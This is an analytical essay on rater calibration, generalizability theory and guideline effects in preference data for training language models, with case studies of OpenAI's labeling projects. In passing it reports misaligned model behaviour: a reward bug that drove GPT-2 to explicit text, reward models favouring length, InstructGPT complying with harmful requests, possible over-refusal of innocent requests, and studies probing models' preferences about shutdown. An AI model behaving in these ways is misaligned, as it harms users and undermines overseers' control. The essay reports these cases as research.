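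It was a mistake to treat a pattern in the scores as an error without checking it against the work. A team may get high scores because it is good, and an employee may score well on everything because they are good at everything. *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy*, a meta-analysis of 10 studies with 1,096 participants, found an average correlation of only 0.05 between measures of such errors and measures of accuracy, so these patterns are almost useless for judging a rater's accuracy.

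It is less certain that error training does harm. *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats* cites several studies in which it had almost no effect on accuracy. In an experiment with 108 raters, *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs* (Pulakos, 1983) found that error training reduced halo without making the ratings more accurate. Raters who received both error training and training aimed directly at accuracy did worse than those who received only the accuracy training. According to Rosales Sánchez and colleagues, the effect depends on what the course focuses on. A course that teaches raters to recognize a suspicious set of scores also shows them how to avoid producing one without judging any better.

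A developer takes the same risk by warning raters about length bias after noticing that they usually choose the longer answer. The warning could help any raters who were choosing answers just for their length. But if the longer answers were mostly better, raters who try to choose short ones more often will make the data worse, even though the drop in the share of long winners will look like an improvement.

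### Teaching a shared standard

Bernardin and Buckley proposed frame-of-reference training in 1981 as an alternative. It teaches raters what good and bad work looks like on each quality they will score. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues describe Bernardin and Buckley's version as starting with the job description, from which raters work out what the job requires. Raters then appraise a fictitious employee and justify their scores. The trainer gives them the correct scores, and the group discusses the differences. Preference projects use a very similar method when raters practise on items that the developer's staff have already answered.

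Researchers usually report the benefit of rater training as an effect size d, the difference in average accuracy between trained and untrained raters divided by the spread within the groups. Woehr and Huffcutt's 1994 meta-analysis, *Rater training for performance appraisal*, found a d of 0.83 for frame-of-reference training. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the average trained rater was more accurate than about 80% of untrained ones. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, included more than four times as many studies and found a d of 0.50, which lowers that share to about 69%. The number of studies and how they measured accuracy may partly explain the lower figure. The later estimate is probably the better guide for a new project.

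Roch and colleagues also found that the benefit depends on how accuracy is measured. One of the measures that improved most was Borman's differential accuracy, which correlates a rater's scores on a quality with the experts' scores across several employees. A rater who scores everyone exactly two points too low still gets a perfect result on this measure. The training thus seems especially good at teaching raters to rank employees as the experts do, and ranking is also what matters when raters compare two answers.

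Gorman tested whether trained raters also adopt the experts' way of thinking. After frame-of-reference training, raters' ideas of how different behaviours relate to good performance were closer to the experts' than a control group's were. Raters whose ideas were closer to the experts' also tended to score more accurately. This supports the intended explanation, that the training works by giving raters someone else's concept of good work.

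Other experiments show less clear benefits. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues gave 85 students and 42 employees different kinds of training and had them rate an office worker in a video. Those who received all the programmes combined came closest to the experts' ratings of how well the worker did the assigned tasks. But training made no difference to the students' ratings of how helpful the worker was to others. Participants got better at remembering events from a short film each time they took the test, whichever training they had received.

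The results from medical schools are mixed too. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* (Thampy, Callanan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of examiners who watch students perform clinical tasks. Most of the studies used frame-of-reference methods. Some found modest gains in reliability or accuracy, while others found little change or harsher marking. In a 2026 trial with 171 assessors from 12 medical schools, one group spent 35 minutes watching an excellent and a borderline performance, learning the expected scores and discussing them. This did not improve accuracy overall, but it did help with borderline performances and brought the most extreme assessors closer to the rest.

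In an interview study in the same review, 16 examiners compared their scores with an expert benchmark, and some dismissed it when they found the reasons for it unconvincing. An organizer who wants uniform marks may see this as a failure of training, but the benchmark may be wrong, or competent examiners may hold different standards. Thampy and colleagues note that the field has not settled whether calibration should make scores converge, teach examiners to reason alike, or both.

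### Where the true scores come from

These studies measure accuracy as closeness to a "true score", which researchers usually derive from experts. In an early example, Borman's *Consistency of Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, fourteen expert judges rated people performing two jobs on tape. The average of their ratings became the true scores for judging the ratings of 146 college students who watched the same tapes. In *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (1979), actors followed scripts that set a realistic level of effectiveness on each quality. A script gives researchers some control over what raters see, but its writer must first decide what effective work looks like.

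The evidence for the 1977 true scores was that the experts agreed closely, with a median correlation of 0.97. The test therefore relied partly on agreement, although it was supposed to measure something more. The agreement shows that the average does not depend much on which of these judges took part, but experts from another company or profession might agree equally well on different scores. Some researchers prefer the term "true score estimates" for this reason.

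Suppose an employee settles a customer's complaint kindly but takes twice the allotted time. Experts at a company that values service give the employee 6 out of 7, while experts at a company that values speed give 3. Untrained raters average 4.5, which is 1.5 points from both scores. After frame-of-reference training at the first company, the raters average 5.8, which is 0.2 points from that company's score and 2.8 from the other's. They also agree with each other much more than before. A researcher who had only the first company's scores would report a large gain in accuracy.

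This is not an objection to the training if the first company wants its own standard applied. Some standards are also not a matter of choice, since experts can establish that an answer contains an arithmetic error. But they have no comparable way to establish that a user should prefer the shorter of two correct answers.

Appraisal researchers can partly avoid this circularity by comparing ratings with something the experts did not score. Gorman cites a 2002 study by Schleicher and colleagues with 122 assessors and 58 people under assessment. Frame-of-reference training improved both the accuracy of the ratings and their criterion-related validity, meaning how well they matched a separate outcome such as job performance. For a developer who wants to predict users' choices, the equivalent outcome is which answers untrained users choose from the same pairs. If calibrated raters predict those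 choices better than uncalibrated raters do, calibration has improved the data for that purpose, even if some of the raters' judgments disagree with the gold labels.

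## Separating the guideline from the raters with generalizability theory

All the raters in a single preference project work under one guideline, so their agreement figures can't show what raters trained to another standard would have chosen. Accuracy scores based on one company's experts have the same limit. Generalizability theory is a statistical framework for dividing the variation in ratings by cause. When a study includes several guidelines, researchers can use it to estimate how much of the variation comes from the raters and how much from their guidelines. Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out the theory in a 1972 book, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*, and Robert Brennan published a textbook on it in 2001. Education researchers use it mostly to design tests.

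### Facets and universe scores

Classical test theory treats a score as a true value plus a single error term. Generalizability theory divides that error by source. Brennan (1992) illustrates this in a teaching module, *Generalizability Theory*, with an imaginary researcher, Mary Smith, who wants to measure how well people write. The people, her objects of measurement, write essays on several prompts, and several raters mark each essay. Prompts and raters are facets, meaning conditions of measurement that could have been different.

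Smith decides which prompts and raters she would accept. A person's universe score is the average mark that person would get across all of those prompts and raters. It serves as the true score, but it depends on Smith's decision, so a colleague who would accept only high-school teachers as raters is measuring something slightly different.

Smith first runs a generalizability study (G study), in which every rater marks every person's essay on every prompt. From these marks she estimates how much of the variance comes from each source. She then uses the estimates in a decision study (D study) to predict how well a planned test would work with, say, three prompts and two raters.

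In preference data, the object of measurement is usually the item, a prompt with two answers. Suppose each rater places an item on a scale from a strong preference for answer B to a strong preference for answer A. If raters are the only facet, the generalizability coefficient is

G = V_item / (V_item + V_error / n)

V_item is the variance of the items' universe scores, V_error is the variance due to raters disagreeing about particular items or making mistakes, and n is the number of raters per item. This is the Spearman–Brown formula again, with the correlation between two raters written as V_item / (V_item + V_error).

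If every rater judges every item under every guideline, the formula has more terms:

G = V_item / (V_item + V_item×guideline / n_g + V_item×rater / n_r + V_residual / (n_g × n_r))

Here n_g is the number of guidelines and n_r the number of raters. V_item×guideline measures how much the items' scores shift relative to one another when the guideline changes. The formula leaves out shifts that affect every item equally, since they don't change how the items rank. A second coefficient, dependability, also includes those shifts as error.

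A researcher can treat a facet as random or fixed. If Smith regards her prompts as a sample from many she could have used, the facet is random, and differences between prompts count as error. In Brennan's example, the variance between people is 0.25. With three prompts and two raters, the error variance is 0.05 from people doing better on some prompts than others, plus 0.04 from the raters and everything else. The generalizability coefficient is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.05 + 0.04) = 0.74.

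Brennan then introduces Sam Jones, who uses Smith's data but would always use the same three prompts. Because Jones treats the prompts as fixed, the 0.05 counts as a real difference between people, and his coefficient is 0.30 / 0.34 = 0.88. Both researchers calculated correctly, but Jones can't claim anything about how people would write on other prompts.

### What a project with one guideline cannot see

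A project that uses one guideline is in Jones's position, even if nobody chose that position. Suppose only two guidelines are reasonable. Both reward correct answers, but one also rewards short answers and the other rewards detailed ones. Raters apply both guidelines perfectly, and correctness and length each move the score one point towards A or B.

| Item | Score under "prefer short" | Score under "prefer detailed" | Average |
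|---|---|---|---|
| A is correct and shorter | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| A is correct and longer | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| A is wrong and shorter | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| A is wrong and longer | −2 | 0 | −1 |

The variance of the four scores under "prefer short" is 2, and the variance of the averages is 1. So half of the variance in a dataset collected under "prefer short" comes from the length rule. The developer of that dataset cannot estimate this share, because doing so requires scores for the same items under different guidelines. With one guideline, the item-by-guideline variance is counted as part of the true differences between items. Kappa and alpha cannot separate the two either.

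The same thing happens when raters make mistakes. In an invented project with one rater per item, the item variance is 0.30, the item-by-guideline variance is 0.30, and everything that involves raters or random error adds 0.40. The developer sees only the sum of the item and item-by-guideline variances, 0.60, and the error. Reliability under the project's guideline is 0.60 / 1.00 = 0.60, but the coefficient for generalizing to other reasonable guidelines is only 0.30 / 1.00 = 0.30.

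The developer now writes a stricter guideline and calibrates the raters to it. Raters had used their own taste on points the old guideline didn't cover. Now they follow a rule on those points, and a different developer's strict guideline would have given them a different rule. Some of the differences between raters have therefore become differences between guidelines. If the three parts become 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10, reliability rises to 0.90 but generalization stays at 0.30.

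Calibration might instead only make raters more careful, which would shrink the error from 0.40 to 0.07 and leave the other two parts unchanged. Reliability would again be 0.90, but generalization would improve to 0.45.

| | Open guideline | Raters make fewer mistakes | Raters learn a strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item variance | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Item-by-guideline variance | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
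| Rater-related and residual variance | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Reliability, one rater | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Generalization, one rater | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Generalization, four raters | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Generalization, unlimited raters | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

A reliability of 0.90 is compatible with either kind of calibration, so the developer cannot tell from it which one took place.

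Adding raters improves generalization only up to a limit. Under the open guideline, four raters per item cut the error from 0.40 to 0.10, which raises generalization to 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43. With unlimited raters the error disappears, but the item-by-guideline variance remains, so generalization cannot exceed 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50. The strict rule lowers this limit to 0.33. With four raters per item, calibrating them to the strict rule raises reliability from 0.86 to 0.97 but lowers generalization from 0.43 to 0.32.

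Giving each of the same four raters a different guideline works better because it divides both the item-by-guideline variance and the error by four. Generalization is then 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70/4) = 0.63.

### The same pattern in a science test

These variances are invented, but real tests show the same pattern with a different hidden condition. In *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory*, Brennan (2000) reanalyses data from a Californian science test in which students did five practical tasks, such as identifying an unknown rock. Three raters scored every student's written answers from 0 to 4, using a rubric that teams of teachers had prepared.

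The variance between students was 0.298. The student-by-task variance was larger, at 0.493, because students who did well on one task often did badly on another. Raters ranked the students almost identically, and the residual was 0.148. By Brennan's formulas, the scores of two raters on a single task would correlate at about 0.84. But the generalizability coefficient across tasks and raters would be only 0.32 for one rater scoring one task, and even unlimited raters would raise it to just 0.38. Adding tasks helps much more. Ten tasks with one rater each give 0.82, while five tasks with three raters each give 0.73, even though that takes 15 scores per student instead of 10.

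If a researcher reported only the correlation between raters on one task, the figure would be high even though the test was poor. Brennan attributes the raters' consistency to well-defined rubrics and good training, so the training seems to have worked, but it could not make one task represent all of science.

The rubric was fixed in this study. Brennan notes that most analyses of such tests use a single rubric, though many others might be possible. If the scores depend on the rubric, interpreting them requires knowing which one the raters used. Likewise, if preference labels depend on the guideline, readers can't interpret a dataset published without it.

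### Kane and the reliability–validity paradox

Generalization from one rater under one guideline is the reliability under that guideline multiplied by the share of the items' apparent variance that would remain if the guideline changed, V_item / (V_item + V_item×guideline). In the starting case, the product is 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30. After the strict rule, it is 0.90 × 0.33, again 0.30. Brennan derives the same product for raters and tasks, and cites Michael Kane's 1982 article *A sampling model for validity* for a similar result.

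Kane's article on standardized measurement distinguishes the observations a procedure allows from the wider universe about which the researcher wants to draw conclusions. Standardizing a condition, for instance by always using the same task, removes one source of variation in scores and so tends to raise reliability. But if the researcher still wants to draw conclusions about all tasks, validity may fall because the scores now come from a narrow part of that universe. This is known as the reliability–validity paradox. In Brennan's version, a test designer makes all the tasks slight variations of one another, so students perform consistently across tasks but the test covers less of the subject. Brennan says designers should generally not raise reliability in ways that lower validity.

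The paradox describes a possible trade-off, but standardization doesn't always reduce validity. If the condition the researcher fixes has little effect on how the items rank, fixing it does little harm to validity. A guideline that only tells raters to read both answers to the end removes careless mistakes and probably doesn't change their preferences. A rule on length, tone or when to refuse is riskier, because reasonable people would write it differently.

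### Eight systems, three raters

*Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026) reports a G study of its own preference data for an emoji benchmark. Eight AI systems summarized the emotion of a sentence in one to five emojis, and three fluent Bangla speakers rated every system's output for 290 Bangla sentences on a scale from 1 to 5. The 6,960 ratings, with none missing, form a fully crossed design. This makes it possible to separate a rater's general generosity from that rater's liking for a particular system.

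The raters' average ratings differed widely, at 2.86, 3.31 and 4.35. Of the variance due to random factors, 29.1% came from who the rater was, 22.9% from raters reacting differently to the same sentence, and 7.3% from the sentences themselves, while 32.6% was residual noise. This breakdown leaves out the systems because Sadab and Sakhawat treated them as a fixed factor. When every source is included, the choice of system accounted for 0.7% of the variation and the choice of rater for 22.1%.

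A conventional test, which averages the three ratings and treats the sentences as the sample, found significant differences between 19 of the 28 pairs of systems. When Sadab and Sakhawat instead treated the three raters as a sample of possible raters, they found no significant differences. The raters' disagreement about the systems was larger than the differences between the systems. Leaving out one rater changed the top-ranked system in two of the three cases, and Claude 3 Haiku ranked first with one pair of raters and last with another.

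The object of measurement here is the system, so the coefficient asks whether new sentences and new raters would put the systems in the same order:

G = V_system / (V_system + V_system×rater / n_r + V_system×sentence / n_s + V_residual / (n_r × n_s))

Sadab and Sakhawat got a coefficient of 0.336 and estimated that reaching 0.8 would take 27 raters. With three raters, adding sentences could never raise it to 0.8, because the system-by-rater variance is divided only by the number of raters. The guideline limits preference data in the same way, because a developer who collects ten times as many comparisons under one guideline has still sampled only one guideline.

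The coefficient of 0.336 is probably too high. Brennan's method of estimating V_system subtracts the raters' disagreement about systems from the observed differences between systems. The published figures give a negative result, which researchers usually set to zero, and the coefficient is then zero too. Using the plain variance of the eight average scores gives a coefficient close to 0.336, but that variance still includes some of the raters' disagreement. So even 27 raters might not be enough. The estimates are also imprecise because they rest on three people, all university-educated and of similar age.

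Sadab and Sakhawat found that emoji use likely explained the systems' order. The average number of emojis a system produced accounted for 78.7% of the variance between the systems' scores. But only one rater strongly preferred more emojis. Another slightly preferred them, and the third had no clear preference. When Sadab and Sakhawat compared only outputs with equal numbers of emojis, the sixth-place system moved to first.

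The developer could easily make these raters agree more by telling them that a good summary uses as few emojis as possible, or that it uses all five. Either rule would probably shrink the rater-related variance, but the two rules would favour different systems. The study used only one set of instructions, so its G study couldn't detect the effect of changing them.

### A study that varied the measuring instrument

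Several research groups have asked AI models about their own preferences, such as whether they would rather avoid being shut down, and reached conflicting results. But the groups used different models, outcomes and prompt wording. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) varied the instructions while asking eight models about the same 15 outcomes. The study used five instruments, or prompt formats, and ran each combination five times. One format asks the model to choose between two described situations. Two others measure how large a drawback must become before the model gives up a reward.

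The object of measurement is a model's profile, meaning how its ranking of the 15 outcomes compares with other models' rankings. After excluding three models that gave too few usable answers, Hung found a variance of 0.028 for the part of the profile that stays the same across instruments, 0.196 for the part that changes with the instrument, and 0.328 for the residual. Excluding the residual, 87.6% of the variance in model profiles depended on the instrument.

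With one instrument and one run, the coefficient is 0.028 / (0.028 + 0.196 + 0.328), or about 0.05. Using five instruments with five runs each raises it to 0.348. By Hung's formula, unlimited runs of a single instrument would raise it only to about 0.12, and reaching 0.80 would take about 38 instruments with five runs each.

The exact figures are less certain than the general result. Hung standardized the scores because the instruments use different units, and Claude, a model that dropped out, had given the same answer to every scored question on one instrument. The five instruments are also less varied than they seem, because the results from choosing and from predicting one's own choice had a correlation of 0.99. However, the share that depended on the instrument stayed between 78% and 93% when Hung removed any one model or instrument. Simulated data with no instrument effect gave an average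 share of 28%, so the method overstates the effect somewhat, but by far too little to explain the result.

### Copying the design for rater guidelines

A developer could run the same kind of study with guidelines in place of instruments and raters in place of repeated runs. Several competent teams would each write a guideline from the same short brief, and raters would then judge the same items under each guideline.

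The developer should assign each rater at random to one guideline, because people who have spent a week learning to prefer short answers can't easily forget it when they switch to another guideline. This design, called nesting, makes some rater-related variances impossible to separate, but the developer can still estimate the item-by-guideline variance. Without random assignment, a difference between two groups of people could look like a difference between two guidelines. For the same reason, the analysis should keep raters who fail calibration. If each group loses the people who disagree with its guideline, the remaining raters will agree more within groups and perhaps less between them.

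Hung's correlations show why the guidelines have to differ in substance. Instruments from the same family agreed closely, but choosing between two situations had almost no correlation with one of the rising-cost formats and a negative correlation, −0.29, with the other. Five paraphrases of one guideline could likewise agree closely and give a misleadingly high coefficient. G studies of AI raters can also miss the guideline's effect. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, varies the AI judge, its temperature setting and the wording of the prompt, but keeps the same rubric in every prompt variant, so the study can't measure the rubric's own effect. The choice of set-up can matter a great deal. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) reports a dependability of just 0.11 for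 a single configuration of model, prompt template and answer format.

The developer should also compute a separate coefficient for each type of item. In Hung's study, the coefficient was 0.89 for questions about human oversight and zero for questions about deleting a model's weights, a difference that a single average would have hidden. In preference data, judgements might generalize well across guidelines when one answer contains a factual error, but not when the answers differ in length. The developer could then keep the judgements about errors and review the rule on length.

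Someone has to decide which guidelines count as reasonable, and generalizability theory doesn't settle that. If the developer includes an absurd guideline, the item-by-guideline variance will be too large and the data will look worse than they are. If all the guidelines come from one company's staff, the variance may be too small. Even a high coefficient doesn't prove that the data match users' choices, because every team might share a mistaken idea of what users like. The developer still has to compare the data with the choices of untrained users.

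### When the guideline should be fixed

A developer can object that the guideline's influence on the data isn't a problem. A company that makes a voice assistant, for example, may have decided that its answers should be short because people have to listen to them. It doesn't care what raters would choose under a rival's guideline, so it regards the item-by-guideline variance as part of what the data should contain. For this company, the right figure after calibration in the worked example is 0.90, and the guideline's greater influence under the strict rule is a sign of success.

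The objection is correct, and generalizability theory allows the developer to treat the guideline as fixed, just as Jones was entitled to fix his prompts. Treating it as random would penalize the voice-assistant developer for carrying out its own policy. But the developer then has to interpret the data as judgements under that named guideline. If it later advertises a reward model trained on them as a model of what people prefer, it is making a claim about a wider universe, and 0.30 is again the relevant figure.

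The same policy can also be written as different guidelines. "Keep answers short" can become a word limit in one document and advice to cut repetition in another, and raters might choose different answers under each. A developer who cares about the policy should therefore hold it fixed and treat the documents that express it as a random facet. Messing's restriction to variants with the same rubric suits the narrower question of whether one document's wording matters.

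Brennan's module explains that if a researcher with two facets treats both as fixed, the error is zero by definition, because every repetition would use exactly the same conditions. A developer who fixed both the guideline and the particular raters would have perfectly reliable data about how those raters use that guideline, but no basis for expecting newly hired raters to choose the same answers.

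## Labelers calibrated to researchers at OpenAI, and Anthropic's lighter instructions

Four projects from 2019 to 2022 set the pattern for collecting preference data on language models. OpenAI ran three and increasingly trained its raters to choose as its researchers would. Anthropic ran the fourth and mostly let its raters decide what made an answer helpful. None of the projects compared two guidelines on the same answers, so none can show exactly how much the guideline changed the data. But the companies published parts of their instructions, and in a few cases the trained model's behaviour seems to reflect a rule from them.

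OpenAI calls its paid raters "labelers," and Anthropic calls its "crowdworkers." These names help distinguish them from the researchers, who also rated answers.

### Labelers who rewarded copying

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on four tasks: continuing book passages cheerfully, continuing them with vivid description, summarizing Reddit posts, and summarizing news articles. Labelers hired through Scale AI, a data-labeling company, saw four outputs at a time and picked the best.

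The instructions for each task were a few lines long. They said that a good summary of a Reddit post was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, while a bad one included information that wasn't in the post. The researchers gave Scale about 100 example comparisons. Scale taught the task to a few trusted labelers, collected items on which several of them agreed, and mixed these into the freelancers' work as a hidden test. Freelancers who did badly lost the job. The test mainly checked whether freelancers agreed with the trusted labelers, and Scale only sometimes compared labels with the researchers' own.

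Two researchers later rated a sample of 100 items. The table shows how often two people picked the same output out of four.

| | Cheerful continuations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25% | 25% |
| Two labelers | 38% (±2) | 46% (±2) |
| A researcher and a labeler | 44% (±5) | 38% (±5) |
| Two researchers | 62% (±5) | 61% (±5) |

On the summaries, labelers agreed with each other more often than with the researchers. The labelers may have shared a standard that the researchers didn't hold, but the margins of error are wide enough that the gap may be due to chance.

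The trained models are better evidence of a different standard. Ziegler and colleagues call them "smart copiers"; they copied whole sentences from the text 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Labelers preferred these summaries to ones written by humans on 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. They slightly preferred a much cruder method, copying the first three sentences, to the models' summaries.

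Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and labelers had instructions to penalize inaccuracy but none about copying. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, the copying model had made only supported statements in 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained on human-written summaries. But this doesn't explain why labelers preferred copied sentences to summaries by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers mainly checked for copying because it is quick. They concluded that labelers were judging something other than the quality the researchers had hoped to teach the model. Charney had similarly objected to fast essay marking because markers can agree by relying on whatever anyone notices at once.

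A programming error in the same project showed how strongly a single rule can affect a reward model. The instructions for cheerful continuations told labelers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful. A bug then flipped the sign of the reward, so the language model learned to write whatever the reward model scored lowest. A second flipped sign kept the text fluent. While the researchers slept, the model learned to produce only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening passage. The reward model had apparently learned to score such text lower than even very sad stories, although the labelers' task was to pick the happiest continuation.

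### Researchers rate first, then train the labelers

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) set out to fix the mismatch in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Their stated reward target was summaries of fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words) that were as good as possible "according to our judgments". They hired labelers because they couldn't do enough comparisons themselves. Coyne would say that these raters extended the developer's judgement, so it made sense to measure their agreement with the researchers.

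The procedure became stricter during the project, but it generally went like this:

1. The researchers compared many summaries themselves. They hired a few labelers to do the same, discussed the disagreements, and then drafted instructions for a larger group.
2. New labelers did paid practice on a shared set of summaries. For some pairs they immediately saw which one the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept the labelers who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.
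3. In the main work, labelers first read each summary without the post and wrote down what they took it to mean. This brought out ambiguities that they might have missed after reading the post. They then marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better.
4. Between 10% and 20% of each labeler's items came from a shared pool. The researchers used these to measure agreement and showed labelers where they had disagreed with others.
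5. The researchers occasionally rated items again to check each labeler against themselves. They answered questions in a shared chat room, where labelers also discussed hard pairs with each other, and held office hours and video calls. They dismissed the lowest performers.

The written instructions list six qualities (essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style) and give more weight to those at the top. They include no fixed rule for trading one against another, which labelers were expected to "pick up through practice and feedback", so part of the guideline was never written down. Bernts and Hak had found unwritten rules slipping into coder training unnoticed, whereas OpenAI planned for them. Labelers also discussed pairs in the chat room, which violated Krippendorff's conditions, so the agreement figures can't show that another team would get the same labels from the document.

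One hard pair of summaries shows what labelers had to learn. In the post, a woman whose mother left when she was 14 writes that she is anxious about shopping for wedding dresses with her future mother-in-law, and that her bridal party is hard to organize. Summary A says she has doubts about trying on dresses and about the bridal party. It covers more of the post, but she never says she doubts whether to try on dresses. Summary B says only that she'll burst into tears and offend her mother-in-law, which is accurate but leaves out most of her situation. Four labelers chose A and three chose B, so 9 of the 21 pairs of labelers agreed, or 43%. Labelers would agree almost perfectly if they had a rule for which quality to put first, choosing B for accuracy or A for coverage.

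### What the summarization project's agreement figures mean

Stiennon and colleagues report several agreement rates for choices between two summaries, leaving out cases where someone was indifferent.

| Who agreed | On which pairs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A labeler and a researcher | Summaries from one baseline model | 77% (±2) |
| Two researchers | Summaries from one baseline model | 73% (±4) |
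| A labeler and a researcher | Estimate for the whole training set | 73% (±3) |
| Two labelers | The training set | 72% |
| The majority of three labelers and a researcher | Training pairs with enough labels | 77%, up from 72% with one labeler |
| Two researchers | Pairs they had discussed | About 95% |

Labelers agreed with a researcher 77% of the time, about as often as another researcher would. Their rate was four points higher than the researchers' own, but that gap is within the margin of error. In 2019, labelers had fallen about 20 points short of the researchers' rate. Matching that rate is a success for a developer who wants labelers to stand in for its own staff.

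But the researchers didn't share a single standard. They agreed with each other 73% of the time, a kappa of about 0.46, which is well below the customary cut-offs. Stiennon and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to difficult and subjective comparisons. After discussion, agreement was about 95%, a kappa of roughly 0.9. Some of these discussions probably corrected a misreading, and others may have settled a matter of taste by agreeing on a convention. Either way, the two verdicts were no longer independent, and the pairs the researchers chose to discuss may not have been typical. Reporting only the 95% would make the task look almost objective.

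Taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researcher from 72% to 77% of pairs. If labelers' errors were independent and all pairs were equally hard, agreement would have risen to 0.72³ + 3 × 0.72² × 0.28 = 81%. The gain was smaller because some pairs were harder than others, or because labelers sometimes shared a preference that differed from the researcher's. OpenAI still usually collected only one label per pair, because it preferred more pairs to more accurate labels.

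Discarding data to clean the dataset generally made the reward model less accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones but still better than nothing, and leaving out labelers with poor agreement didn't help either. This fits the simulations by Reidsma and Carletta, in which a model could learn well from labels with random errors. But the result comes from one summarization dataset whose labelers had already passed a test of agreement, so filtering may have different effects elsewhere. Later datasets such as HelpSteer were filtered for agreement.

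### Which tastes survived the calibration

On news articles, the calibrated labelers still preferred the first three sentences to the human-written reference summaries. This time the researchers read a sample of the judgements to check whether the labelers were wrong. In 20 of 143 cases, labelers had scored the copied sentences at least three points higher on a seven-point scale. Of those 20 reference summaries, 13 left out a key point and 10 added information that wasn't in the article, probably because the news sites had written them as highlights for readers who could already see the headline. The researchers generally agreed with the labelers. So some of the 2019 labelers' preference for copied sentences, which had looked like a shortcut, may have been a fair judgement of poor reference summaries.

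Labelers' choices on Reddit posts did change. In 2019 they preferred a post's first three sentences to the poster's own summary 97% of the time, but copied sentences did badly in the 2020 evaluations. The training may have taught labelers to value something else, but Stiennon and colleagues had also removed very short reference summaries, which were usually poor, so copied sentences were compared with better summaries.

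Length was harder to separate from quality. Conciseness comes fifth of the six qualities in the instructions, and Stiennon and colleagues call the trade-off between length and coverage an arbitrary decision. The models trained on this feedback wrote longer summaries, and length explains about a third of the larger model's advantage over one trained only on human-written summaries. Once the researchers controlled for length, people still preferred the larger model's summaries to the references about 65% of the time.

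The reward model also favored longer summaries more than its raters did. When someone had improved a summary by shortening it, human evaluators preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time. The guideline can't be the only cause of this bias, since the people working from it were less biased than the model.

Stiennon and colleagues thought it fairly straightforward to decide what makes a good summary, but wrote that researchers' labels are probably not an appropriate gold standard for tasks where people may disagree about the right behaviour. For those tasks, they wrote that developers should hire people from the affected groups and involve them in defining good behaviour.

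### InstructGPT and a change of priority

OpenAI trained InstructGPT mostly on requests that customers had sent to its models, such as requests to write stories, brainstorm or answer questions (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Labelers ranked four to nine outputs for each request.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after a screening test. Candidates had to flag sensitive text and rank outputs much as the researchers did, and write good replies to sensitive requests. They also named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. The usual cut-off was 75% agreement with the researchers on both flagging and ranking, though OpenAI applied it flexibly. In the summarization project, two researchers had agreed only 73% of the time, so a researcher might have scored just below the cut-off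 on equally hard items. The test made it less likely that someone whose tastes were consistent but different from the researchers' would supply any training data.

The screened labelers agreed with each other 72.6% (±1.5) of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also hired labelers from the same vendors without screening them. This second group, which produced no training data, agreed 77.3% (±1.3) of the time, so screening doesn't seem necessary for this level of agreement. However, screening selected people for agreement with the researchers rather than with each other, and the two groups may have rated outputs of different difficulty.

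The held-out labelers preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the training labelers did. In a second test, the researchers divided the training labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of labelers in those four groups with 72.4% accuracy and the choices of the remaining group with 69.6%. Both results suggest that the models hadn't just learned the quirks of particular labelers. In terms of generalizability theory, the tests varied the raters but weren't designed to vary the guideline. The results support a claim about other people OpenAI might hire and instruct, but they don't show what the customers who wrote the requests would have chosen.

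OpenAI changed the guideline between training and the final evaluation, but not as an experiment. While labelers produced the training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. It reversed that order for the final evaluation, for which the published instructions read, "For most tasks, being harmless and truthful is more important than being helpful." Labelers could make an exception if one output was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or loans. For borderline cases, they were told to ask which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

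Suppose a user asks for an advertisement saying that a vitamin cures flu. Output A is lively and includes the false claim, and output B leaves the claim out. Under the training priority, a careful labeler would probably choose A. Under the evaluation priority, the same labeler should choose B, since the exception doesn't cover medical advice. Even if all the labelers agreed with each other at each stage, their evaluation label could be the opposite of their training label.

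Ouyang and colleagues said they "really care about" truthfulness and harmlessness, but they trained for helpfulness because teaching a model to refuse raised design questions they weren't ready to answer. Acceptable risk differs between applications, and a model might learn to refuse innocent requests. They wrote that perhaps InstructGPT's greatest limitation was that, in most cases, it did what the user asked even if that could cause harm. When told to be toxic, it was much more toxic than GPT-3. Training on labels that put helpfulness first would encourage this behavior, although InstructGPT's greater ability to follow instructions of any kind could also have contributed.

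Labelers still preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% (±3) of the time in the final evaluation. Only 6.9% of the requests used to train the reward model had sensitive content, so the order of priorities probably made no difference to most comparisons. The overall preference rate can therefore be high under either guideline, even if labelers would choose differently under each one on the few requests where the criteria conflict.

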